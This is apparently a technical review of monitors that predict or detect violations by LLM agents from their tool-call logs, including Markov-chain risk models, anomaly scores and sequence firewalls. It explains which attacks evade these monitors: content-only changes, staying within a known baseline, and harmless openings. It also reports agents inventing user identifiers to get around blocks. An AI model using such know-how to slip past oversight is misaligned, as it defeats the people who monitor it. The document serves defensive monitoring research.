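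The operator can correct for this by recording the highest running score in each held-out session and setting the threshold from those values. A warm-up period also helps. Cho and colleagues activate their monitor only after 10% of the average run length, or about nine steps for SWE-agent. The support agent's sessions average fewer than five transitions, so the same rule would delay its monitor by less than one step.

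The timing of an alarm also depends on where the monitor sits. A monitor that reads the log after each tool call can flag session B only after the email has been sent. If the monitor sits between the agent and its tools, it can calculate the surprisal of a requested call before the call runs, so a threshold on the largest surprisal would let it hold the email for approval.

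## Can the chain predict a violation before it happens?

SafetyDrift (Dhodapkar and Pishori) and ProbGuard (Wang, Wei and colleagues) use a Markov chain to predict when an AI agent will commit a violation, and both gave early warnings in their tests. However, the type of task alone could account for SafetyDrift's detection rate, and ProbGuard's strictest settings also stopped most of the runs that would have finished safely.

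### How an absorbing chain works

The chain never leaves an absorbing state, and its other states are transient. If the transient states come first, the transition matrix splits into four blocks:

P = [Q, R; 0, I],

where the semicolon separates the upper rows from the lower ones. Q holds the probabilities of moving between transient states, and R holds the probabilities of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. In the lower rows, 0 is a block of zeros and I is the identity matrix, because an absorbing state leads only to itself.

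If the agent starts in transient state i, the entry of Qᵏ in row i and column j is the probability that it is in transient state j after k steps. Adding these probabilities over every k gives the expected number of visits to j before absorption:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹.

Each row of the fundamental matrix N sums to the expected number of steps before absorption, and the product NR gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state.

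To predict a violation within a limited number of steps, h, the monitor uses Pʰ instead. The entry in row i and the violation column is the probability that an agent now in state i reaches a violation within h steps. This works because the violation state is absorbing, so an agent that reaches it early is still there at step h.

Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated this matrix from 285 training sessions:

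| Current level | SAFE | MILD | ELEVATED | CRITICAL | VIOLATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| MILD | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| ELEVATED | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| CRITICAL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| VIOLATED | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

CRITICAL is the easiest row to check by hand, because an agent at that level either stays there or commits a violation. The chance of a violation within five steps is

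1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30.

The published figure is 29.5%, and rounding in the 0.93 explains the difference. The expected time to a violation is 1/0.07, or about 14 steps. The same methods give these results for all four transient levels:

| Current level | Violation within 5 steps | Expected steps to a violation | Violation eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 27% | 14.2 | 100% |
| MILD | 45% | 11.0 | 100% |
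| ELEVATED | 30% | 14.3 | 100% |
| CRITICAL | 30% | 14.3 | 100% |

### Why every agent eventually violates

Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude from the last column that any agent left unsupervised for long enough will violate safety. They attribute this to the design of their states, in which data exposure and tool power can rise but never fall. The more direct cause is that the chain has no state for finishing the task. VIOLATED is the only absorbing state and every other state can reach it, so the chain must eventually end there. But 171 of the 357 sessions finished without a violation.

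Adding a safe ending to the chain changes the probability that the agent ever commits a violation. Suppose an agent at CRITICAL has a 7% chance of a violation at each step and a 20% chance of finishing its task. The probability is then 0.07/(0.07 + 0.20), or 26%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* builds its chains with one absorbing state for success and another for failure, so NR gives the probability of each outcome.

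Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop, so their monitor uses a limited number of steps. The five-step figures still assume that the session will last another five steps. Their sessions averaged 8.3 steps, so an agent that is nearly finished has less time to commit a violation than the calculation assumes.

### How SafetyDrift assigns risk

SafetyDrift uses twelve rules, applied in order, to turn its record of data access, tool use and reversibility into a risk level. For example, access to credentials alone is ELEVATED, and running code after accessing credentials is CRITICAL. If the agent has accessed sensitive data and takes an irreversible action over the network, the level is VIOLATED.

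To collect data, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on the language model Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment. They wrote 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories, and ran each task five to ten times. The categories differed enormously:

| Category | Sessions | Sessions with a violation | Estimated risk within 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from MILD, 96.9% from ELEVATED |
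| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% from every level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% from every level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% from every level |

They therefore fitted a separate matrix to each task category. The pooled matrix is misleading because it gives MILD a higher published five-step risk (46.3%) than CRITICAL (29.5%). In their data, MILD steps came disproportionately from communication and research tasks, where every session ended in a violation, while CRITICAL steps came from all four categories.

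An invented example shows how pooling task categories can reverse the order of risk. Suppose the risk of a violation at the next step is 20% from MILD and 30% from CRITICAL in communication tasks, but 1% and 2% in technical tasks. If 60% of MILD steps and 10% of CRITICAL steps come from communication tasks, and the rest come from technical tasks, the pooled risks are 12.4% from MILD and 4.8% from CRITICAL. CRITICAL is riskier in both categories but looks safer overall, which is called Simpson's paradox.

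The rules for assigning states also make violations harder to predict. An agent that has only read sensitive data is at MILD, but a single email can move it straight to VIOLATED. A system administration agent that holds credentials and runs code is at CRITICAL, even though it may never need to send anything out.

At run time, the monitor works out the risk level that the agent's proposed action would lead to, then looks up the probability of a violation for that level and task category. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the monitor can block the action, warn the agent or ask a person for approval. The check takes less than a microsecond.

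Dhodapkar and Pishori compared the monitor with three simpler ones on 72 test sessions:

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Keyword rules for risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging one action at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model judging with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |

SafetyDrift's alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, and mostly between two and seven steps before it.

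The comparison favours SafetyDrift because the other monitors were not designed to predict violations. The language-model judges had to decide whether the current action was a violation, not whether one was likely later. The keyword monitor flagged any use of a network tool, which every violation requires, so it would have flagged every violating step. Its detection rate was only 44.7%, probably because an alarm at the violating step itself came too late to count.

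### Could the task category explain the result?

A much simpler monitor could ignore the agent's actions and flag every data-handling and communication session. Across all sessions, it would catch 180 of the 186 violating ones (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe ones (11.7%). These detection and false-positive rates are almost the same as SafetyDrift's. The paper reports no such baseline.

The match is even closer on the test set, which held about a fifth of the sessions from each category and outcome. SafetyDrift flagged 36 violating sessions and 4 safe ones, exactly a fifth of 180 and of 20.

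The published probabilities suggest a reason. A monitor that used one threshold between 5% and 56% for every category would flag every data-handling session, because the risk there is at least 56% from every risk level. It would also flag every communication session, because all of them ended in a violation and an agent has to pass through a higher risk level before reaching a violation. It would flag no system administration or debugging session, because the risk there is always below 5%. Dhodapkar and Pishori found the best balance between detection and false alarms at thresholds of 40% to 50%, which are within this range. This could also explain why a second-order chain gave the same detection and false-positive rates as the first-order one.

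According to the paper, SafetyDrift usually raises its alarm only when the agent reaches MILD, so the category alone doesn't explain the timing. A monitor based only on category would raise its alarm at the start of the session, before the agent had done anything. The operator can use SafetyDrift's alarm to decide when to start holding outgoing messages for approval.

A better test of the chain would use only the data-handling sessions, the one category with a substantial number of both safe and violating sessions. That category has 16 violating and 4 safe sessions, so a fifth of it would be just four sessions, too few to give a reliable answer.

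Another weakness is that the same rules define the monitor's states and decide which sessions count as violations, so the test measures how well the chain predicts the later output of those rules. Because the rules ignore what an email contains, a language-model judge that correctly classified an email as harmless would be marked wrong if the agent had read sensitive data beforehand.

A small comparison with another model also suggests that the task matters. In 19 sessions with Claude Haiku, violations occurred in every communication session and in 60% of data-handling sessions, the same rates as in the matching Claude Sonnet sessions. The probability of moving from MILD to VIOLATED was 11.6% for Haiku and 11.9% for Sonnet. The sample is too small to establish that the chain works across models.

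In deployment, the monitor would also have to identify the task's category. Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest inferring it from the agent's instructions, but they did not measure how often that inference would be wrong. If the monitor mistook a communication task for system administration, it would use risk estimates below 5% and could miss the leak.

### How ProbGuard calculates the chance of staying safe

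Wang, Wei and colleagues posted ProbGuard in August 2025 and revised it in 2026. Each of its states is a combination of answers to yes-or-no questions, called predicates. For a household agent, the predicates might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than a set limit. These three predicates allow at most eight states. The unsafe state is the one in which the stove is on and the agent has been out of the kitchen for longer than the limit.

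ProbGuard learns the transition probabilities from past runs. A model checker, a program that tests whether a model satisfies a formal property, then calculates the probability that the agent will never reach the unsafe state. If the unsafe state is absorbing, this probability is one minus the entry of NR in the current state's row and the unsafe state's column. The calculation took 430 milliseconds on average, but the result depends only on the current state, so ProbGuard can calculate the results in advance and store them. Looking one up took 5 to 28 milliseconds for models with up to 16 states.

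This probability has no time limit, so it is useful only if the chain can also end safely, as when a car reaches its destination. Otherwise, the probability has the same problem as SafetyDrift's long-run figures.

Some safety rules include time limits. In one traffic rule, a car must start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. ProbGuard divides the ten seconds into 100 control cycles and adds a countdown to the state. The countdown has 101 waiting positions, from 100 down to 0, plus one for "no deadline" and one for "violation". A chain with ten states could therefore grow to 1,030 states, but the monitor can then treat a missed deadline as an ordinary absorbing state.

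The operator sets a threshold θ, and ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below it. A higher θ is stricter. In one example, an agent plans to leave the kitchen while the stove is on, and its probability of staying safe is 0.86. With θ = 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning with the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition to the agent's prompt, but the agent still chooses what to do next.

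### When small errors matter

The number of observations per state needed to guarantee that ProbGuard's safety probability is accurate grows with B², where B is a conditioning number that limits how much an error in a transition probability can change the final result:

error in the safety probability ≤ B × largest transition error.

For the household agent, B was between 1 and 481. For driving, it was between 10 million and 100 million because the car so rarely changes state.

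Suppose a car leaves its current state for its destination with probability 8 in a million and for a violation with probability 2 in a million. Its eventual risk of a violation is 2/(8 + 2), or 20%. If the probability of a violation is estimated as 4 in a million, the estimated risk becomes 4/(8 + 4), or 33%. An error of 2 in a million therefore raises the estimated risk by 13 percentage points. Smoothing can cause a larger error, since one invented transition in 100,000 observations adds 10 in a million to the estimate, five times the true probability of a violation.

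Wang, Wei and colleagues therefore used unsmoothed frequencies for driving, but their 30 runs per scenario were too few for the guarantee to hold. Their results are evidence of how the monitor performed in those scenarios, but not of whether its probabilities are accurate. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would not cover errors caused by predicates that omit something important.

### The driving tests

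The driving system in these tests was Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written control code and does not use a language model. The tests covered seven scenarios that ended in a violation, and ProbGuard gave these warning times in seconds:

| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
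| Red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False-positive rate on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

ProbGuard gave some warning in every scenario, but the length varied widely. At θ = 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a setting that also flagged every safe run, so an alarm at that setting does not help anyone tell a dangerous drive from a safe one.

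The 0% false-positive rate may also be too low. Wang, Wei and colleagues used the safe runs to choose the threshold, so they would need new runs to estimate how often it raises false alarms in practice.

The paper also compares ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close values such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. ProbGuard usually gave more advance warning. But the paper reports no false-positive rates for REDriver, so the comparison does not show which monitor better balances early warnings against false alarms.

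### The household tests

The household agent used the language model GPT-4o-mini. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested two responses to an alarm: stopping the run, or warning the agent and letting it continue. The last two columns of the table below compare each setting with the agent without a monitor.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Reduction in unsafe runs | Reduction in completed tasks |
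|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

At its strictest setting, the stopping monitor prevented 94% of unsafe runs but also cut completed tasks by 82%. Stopping runs at random would reduce both by the same percentage, so the useful result is the 12-point gap.

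The figures also give a rough estimate of how well the predictions separate unsafe runs from safe ones. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%, so each run was probably counted as either unsafe or completed. If so, the last two columns for the stopping monitor are its detection and false-positive rates. Joining the four points into an ROC curve gives an AUROC of about 0.63, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

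Warning the agent worked much better than stopping it. Warnings reduced unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by only 20%, because a false alarm no longer ended the task. However, the experiment didn't test the same warning at every step or at random times. When used to stop runs at θ = 0.9, the alarm ended most of those that would otherwise have succeeded, so most runs in the warning test probably received a warning too. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from reminding the agent about safety rather than from the chain's predictions.

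*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, gives its lowest certainty rating to the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings, which comes from one study in two narrow settings. The review also describes an experiment on agents that carry out transactions for users, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions. But in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents invented user identifiers to get around the blocks.

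An intervention can affect prediction because it can change the behaviour that the chain describes. ProbGuard learns its transition probabilities before deployment and does not update them during monitoring. After a block or a warning, the agent may act in ways that were rare in the original logs. Dantas and colleagues argue that warnings can avoid the problem with blocking because they leave the agent free to choose a safer route. The household results are consistent with this, but none of the studies in the review compared warnings and blocking on the same tasks.

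### Defining the bad state

A chain can predict only the harms that someone has defined. Both of SafetyDrift's rules for a violation require an irreversible action over the network. If an agent permanently deleted a company's internal files without using the network, SafetyDrift would rate the session MILD, however much damage the deletion did. ProbGuard takes its predicates from the safety rule, so a monitor for an unattended stove would not detect an overflowing sink.

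Anomaly scoring could catch the file deletion without a rule against it, if such deletions are rare in the baseline. An operator can use both methods on the same log. Each may need its own set of states, because tool names may suit one method and risk levels the other.

Labelled outcomes can help to choose the states for prediction. Cho and colleagues group the original labels A into a smaller set of states C by minimising

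I(C; A) − β I(C; Y),

where Y is the outcome of the run and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term favours simpler states, and the second favours states that help to predict the outcome. A larger β gives more weight to prediction. On eight labelled datasets, this raised the AUROC for predicting failure by an average of 0.044. The largest gain was 0.143, on the safety tests in ATBench.

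Turning either rules or labels into probabilities still requires examples of the bad outcome. SafetyDrift's estimates for code debugging are based on at most two violating sessions.

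## How much misbehaviour shows in the order of tool calls?

In published tests, the order of an agent's tool calls is a strong signal of attacks that bring in a tool at an unusual point. It is a weak signal of attacks that alter only the text passing through familiar tools, since these can leave the order unchanged. Most of these tests combine order with other information, such as message length, so the headline figures usually overstate what order contributes.

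### Four kinds of change

Misbehaviour can introduce a new tool, put familiar tools in an unusual order, repeat steps in a loop, or change only the arguments and content of the calls. The support agent, whose usual path is *search, read, write, email*, can illustrate all four:

| Change | Example | Effect in a chain over tool names |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent calls *delete*, which never appears in the log | The baseline has no state for this step |
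| Unusual order | It sends an email straight after reading a file | One transition scores 7.94 bits |
| Loop | It reads twenty files in a row | The session averages 2.38 bits per transition, compared with a normal 1.02 |
| Content only | It follows its usual path but emails the file to an outsider | The session averages 0.44 bits, the same as a harmless one |

A Markov chain over tool names can at most detect when an agent calls a new tool, calls tools in an unusual order or gets stuck in a loop. A list of permitted tools would also catch the new tool. If a harmful session differs from a harmless one only in the content of its calls, both have the same sequence of states, so no threshold can separate them. An adversary who knows the baseline may also stay within it.

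### Predicting failed runs

Cho and colleagues tested whether logs reveal failure on nine sets of runs with known outcomes. For each set, they trained a classifier on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. The classifier combined 200 small decision trees. Its inputs were five features based on surprisal, the number of visits to each state, message lengths, error rates and some measures of timing. It gave these results on the held-out runs:

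| Dataset | Agent's work | Runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 8,337 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop software | 5,000 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 0.779 |
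| OSWorld | Desktop software | 2,166 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | Coding, synthetic data | 500 | 0.703 |

In every set except ATBench, a bad run is one that failed at its task, which is not the same as an attack.

Tests on the two coding datasets give a better idea of how much of the signal comes from the action sequence. They compared simpler detectors on the same held-out runs:

| Information used | SWE-agent | SWE-smith |
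|---|---|---|
| How often each label appears, without order | 0.694 | 0.708 |
| How often each transition appears | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| Markov-chain cross-entropy | 0.452 | 0.719 |
| Likelihood ratio of two Markov chains | 0.626 | 0.711 |
| Features of each state, including message length and errors | 0.813 | 0.718 |

Counting transitions instead of single labels added almost nothing. On SWE-agent, the cross-entropy score, which is a mean surprisal, did slightly worse than chance.

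The comparison probably understates the value of order, though. Commands and replies alternate in these logs, so counting transitions adds little to counting commands and doesn't capture which command followed which. A fairer test would count pairs of consecutive commands.

Successful and failed runs were also about equally predictable. Cho and colleagues found that their entropy rates, the average uncertainty about the next step given the last three labels, differed by at most 0.07 bits. A monitor that looks only for unpredictable behaviour therefore has little basis for telling them apart.

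The failures on SWE-agent help to explain this. Automatic clustering split them into two groups. In the first, with 44% of the failures, the agent got stuck in a loop of edits. In the second, with 56%, almost every run reached the normal final step of submitting its code. Those runs presumably failed because the code was wrong, and a list of actions doesn't include the code.

Several of the most useful features also came from outside the action sequence. On SWE-agent, reaching the submission step was the best sign of success, but long edit messages and editing errors were among the best signs of failure. On SWE-smith, the three strongest features were the length of tool outputs, the length of edit commands and the editor's error rate.

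ATBench comes closest to a test for harm, because it marks runs as safe or unsafe. A classifier that used only counts of each label had an AUROC of 0.553, barely above chance. Another, using features that measured how strongly a run's states and transitions were associated with unsafe outcomes, reached 0.703. The 0.894 in the first table required the full set of features and a more powerful classifier. Some of that last increase may come from message lengths and errors, but the change of classifier makes it impossible to tell how much.

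### Catching a failure before the run ends

Prediction is harder while the run is still in progress. On SWE-agent, a simpler classifier than the one above had an AUROC of 0.656 after a quarter of the run, 0.726 after half and 0.773 at the end. General statistics about the run, without the features of each state, gave 0.456, 0.677 and 0.753 at the same points. The features of each state helped most early on, when an alarm could save the most work.

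Cho and colleagues also built an online monitor with simple rules, based mainly on how often a run cycles through earlier states. On SWE-agent, it caught 95.5% of failing runs and on average raised the alarm 32% of the way through. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because so many runs failed. The published figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 84% of successful runs.

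A stricter threshold on cycling made the alarms more reliable but missed more failures:

| Cycle-rate threshold | Precision | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 37% |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 10% |
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 0% |

The strictest setting could be useful for restarting agents that are clearly stuck. But the test set had only about 63 successful runs, so the true false-positive rate at that setting could still be almost 5%.

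The monitor worked less consistently on other datasets. For the airline agent, 76% of the monitor's alarms were correct, compared with a failure rate of about 60% across all runs. For the retail agent, only 31% were correct, slightly less than if the monitor had flagged runs at random. On SWE-smith, its alarms were correct no more often than if it had flagged every run.

Cho and colleagues also rebuilt ProbGuard and ran it on five of their datasets. Its mean AUROC was 0.641 (range 0.525 to 0.723), compared with 0.817 for their own classifier. For each dataset, they reported ProbGuard's best result from 20 settings, which favoured it.

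Other parts of the comparison put ProbGuard at a disadvantage. The logs had no equivalent of its hand-written predicates, so Cho and colleagues used the action labels as states and treated the labels most associated with failure as unsafe. ProbGuard also produced one risk score for each run, while their classifier combined many features. The result is evidence that action labels alone are a poor basis for this kind of prediction, but it doesn't measure how well ProbGuard works when someone has defined the dangerous state.

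### Attacks that change the content

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers to separate attacked sessions from harmless ones. The agents called their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, files and databases, with 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacks changed the arguments sent to a tool, the tool's response or, in about 82% of cases, both.

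Zavrak compared two ways of describing a call. The metadata version recorded the tool's name, the length of the response and a number calculated from the arguments. This number is the same whenever the arguments are the same but carries no information about their meaning. The content version used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, for both the arguments and the response. A neural network then classified each session as a graph, with links between neighbouring calls and between calls that shared data. Its AUROC depended on whether the test tasks had also appeared in training:

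| Information | Test tasks not seen in training | Sessions split at random |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The metadata gave only a weak signal on unseen tasks. A second type of network also averaged 0.640, but this figure is approximate because the standard deviation over three runs was 0.106.

The random split raised the metadata result to 0.898 by letting the detector memorise tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector can learn which sets of tools usually come with an attack label in training and then recognise the same tasks in the test. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well it would detect attacks on a new task. SafetyDrift's test had a similar weakness, because the type of task alone could account for its detection rate.

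Memorisation may also have raised some of the figures that Cho and colleagues reported. They split runs at random, and their three tau2-bench datasets contain runs by four language models on identical tasks. A classifier could therefore have learned which tasks were difficult, which may have inflated the AUROC of 0.941 for the telecoms agent.

The order of calls added little information beyond their content. When Zavrak removed the links between calls, the AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.896. The best result on unseen tasks, 0.975, came from decision trees that used only the average and maximum of the embeddings over the whole session, so they had no information about the order of calls.

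Some attacks were difficult to detect even with content. In one run, the network caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses and 81.8% of those that changed only responses, but only 36.8% of those that changed only arguments. Replacing one file path with another may alter the text so little that the change looks like normal variation.

None of these classifiers was a Markov chain, and all of them trained on labelled attacks, which an operator may not have. The links in the graph also had no direction, so the metadata classifier could not distinguish a read followed by an email from an email followed by a read. A Markov chain can, so the result of 0.64 is not a strict limit on what order can reveal. But the attacks in RAS-Eval mostly did not change which tools the agent chose, so a chain would probably have had little to detect.

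The advantage of reading content may also be inflated in these results, because the harmless sessions came from eight language models while every attack targeted just one, glm-4-flash. A detector that reads the text could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak checked for this in the metadata, where a classifier could not pick out glm-4-flash's harmless sessions (AUROC 0.41). There were too few of those sessions to repeat the attack test on that model alone.

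Zavrak also tested detectors on ATBench, where the best AUROC was 0.784. ATBench's sessions have a median of two or three tool calls, and 999 sessions together use 2,084 different tools. A chain over tool names would have very few transitions to score in a typical session and almost no data on most of them.

### Attacks that change the order

In *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, Dang (2026) got much better results from the order of tool calls, largely because many of the attacks ended in a tool that the agent would not normally use at that point. Dang's firewall, Praetor, sits between an agent and its tools and blocks any call that does not fit the sequences in a set of harmless sessions.

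Each of Praetor's states contains the current tool and the three before it, so the tools allowed next depend on the last four calls. Praetor either permits or forbids a transition, without assigning it a probability. Its rules resemble the list of system-call pairs that Forrest and colleagues kept, but take more previous calls into account. Praetor also deletes states that have fewer than three outgoing transitions in the data.

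Praetor then checks the arguments of each permitted call. Numbers must fall within the range seen in the harmless sessions, widened slightly, and choices from a fixed list must match an earlier value. Free text must have an embedding close to those of earlier examples. Sensitive arguments, such as file paths, must match an earlier value exactly.

The customer-service version used 400 training sessions and 15 tools. On average, only 1.8 of those tools were permitted at any point. Dang tested Praetor on attacks from Agent Security Bench, a public collection of attacks on agents, with 1,000 attempts for each of five attack types in each scenario. In the three scenarios with structured work (customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration), these shares of attacks succeeded:

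| Defence | Multi-step data theft | Tool poisoning | Average of all five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Aegis | 35.0% | 6.0% | 12.8% |
| Praetor | 0.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Praetor and Aegis | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

Aegis, another firewall, looks for known attack patterns and unusual event frequencies but does not track the order of calls within a session. The largest difference was in multi-step data theft, where each call can look acceptable by itself.

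Praetor did worse when the agent's work was more varied. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% of the time against a research agent, which brought the average over all five scenarios to 5.6%.

Dang also counted why Praetor blocked the data-theft attempts. In some cases the final tool was missing from the agent's normal vocabulary, and in the others the tool was familiar but came at the wrong point:

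| Scenario | Tool missing from vocabulary | Familiar tool in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 42% | 58% |
| Database administration | 28% | 72% |
| Operating-system tasks | 15% | 85% |

A list of permitted tools would have stopped a substantial minority of the customer-service attacks, but detecting the rest required checking the order of calls. The exact split is doubtful because the paper gives *read_db* as an example of a tool missing from the list but elsewhere counts three permitted paths that end in it.

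In a separate test, each attack began with three harmless steps. All of these attacks succeeded when Praetor's states included only one earlier tool, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. A first-order list of permitted pairs would also have accepted the attacks that got past the one-tool setting, although a Markov chain's probabilities might have marked some of their transitions as rare. Three earlier tools may have been enough only because the harmless opening was also three steps long. Tan and Maxion found a similar connection between window length and the attacks in system-call data.

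### What the argument checks contribute

The argument checks account for part of Praetor's success. When Dang turned off the comparison of free text, the success rate of tool-poisoning attacks rose from 3.0% to 18.5%. Without any firewall it was 68.3%, so checking the order of calls, together with the remaining checks, still stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

In another experiment, Dang attached 1,000 data-theft sequences to harmless openings. Only 14 followed a permitted order, and the argument checks stopped all of them. Fourteen is too few to show that the checks are reliable, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of such sequences that would get through runs from 0% to 23.2%. Dang concludes that exact matching of sensitive arguments is the last line of defence.

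Praetor broke 2 of 100 held-out harmless tasks (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7.0%). It added a median of 2.2 milliseconds to each call. Comparing embeddings took about 1.6 milliseconds for calls with free text, so checking the order was very fast.

The test data may have made the attacks easier to recognise. The attacks came from Agent Security Bench, but the harmless customer-service sessions came from ToolBench. Some attacks could therefore have looked unusual because of how Agent Security Bench represents tasks, rather than because they were malicious. A stronger test would also measure how often Praetor blocks harmless tasks from Agent Security Bench.

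*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) combines order and content more explicitly. Its detector learns the normal structure of tool calls, then checks whether the content of a session makes sense. In one example, an agent directs patients to hospital departments. Choosing a department before analysing the symptoms breaks the normal order. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows the normal order, but the content is wrong.

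Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a healthcare agent and a corporate purchasing agent, with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal behaviours for each. It reached F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. These scores cover violations of both order and meaning, so they don't measure the value of order alone. The researchers created the benchmark themselves, but they report that TraceAegis also detected attacks by a technology company's internal testers.

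Two open-source tools, agent-cfi and agentnorm, also compare an agent's actions with its normal behaviour. No independent evaluation of either appears to be available, and agentnorm's published false-alarm figures come from the project's own simulations. The results for Praetor and TraceAegis come from their developers too. The rebuilt version of ProbGuard is the closest to an outside test of any of these monitors, and it measured task failure instead of attacks.

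## Why do these monitors raise false alarms?

When harmful sessions are rare, most of a monitor's alarms will be false even if it classifies most sessions correctly. Long sessions make this worse because they give the monitor more chances to be wrong. Harmless steps that never appeared in the logs also make it worse.

### When bad sessions are rare

The base rate is the share of sessions that are bad. In the test set that Dhodapkar and Pishori used for SafetyDrift, 38 of 72 sessions were bad, and 36 of the monitor's 40 alarms were right (90%). Suppose instead that a company runs 100,000 sessions and one in 1,000 is bad. At the published detection rate of 94.7% and false-positive rate of 11.8%, the counts would be roughly:

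| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 11,788 | 88,112 | 99,900 |

Only 0.8% of the alarms would be right. Staff would have to open about 125 flagged sessions for every real violation.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate / false-positive rate).

SafetyDrift's ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate is 94.7/11.8, or about 8. In the test set, an alarm raised the odds of a violation from 38:34 to about 9:1. If one session in 1,000 contains a violation, the same alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to about 8:999.

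The 95% confidence interval for SafetyDrift's false-positive rate runs from 5% to 27%. In this example, precision would be 1.9% at the lower rate and 0.3% at the higher one. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag only about one in 1,050 harmless sessions. To show with 95% confidence that it met this standard, a tester would need to run it on about 3,200 harmless sessions without any false alarms.

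Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made the same argument about break-ins to computer systems. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test alone, ignoring how common the problem is. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, but only one person in 10,000 has the disease. So someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

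Axelsson then imagined a small Unix installation that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so if the records are divided into events of ten, 2 events in 100,000 are intrusions. The precision of the alarms depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate per event | False alarms per day | Precision |
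|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of people who run power stations, mills and large ships suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. By that standard, even the 58% in the table is barely acceptable.

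Axelsson compared published detectors with the required false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Two statistical anomaly detectors had rates at least ten times too high. The hidden Markov model that Warrender and colleagues tested on system calls came close to meeting the requirement. Axelsson concluded that anomaly detection might have a long way to go, but the hidden Markov model was also an anomaly detector, trained only on normal behaviour, so anomaly detection had performed better than that conclusion suggests. The comparison is rough, since Warrender and colleagues counted false alarms per system call and each of Axelsson's events contains ten records.

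Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, and the rate of one bad session in 1,000 is also an assumption. An operator can estimate the real rate by having people review randomly chosen sessions, but if it is one in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sessions would contain only one bad session on average.

### Many checks in one session

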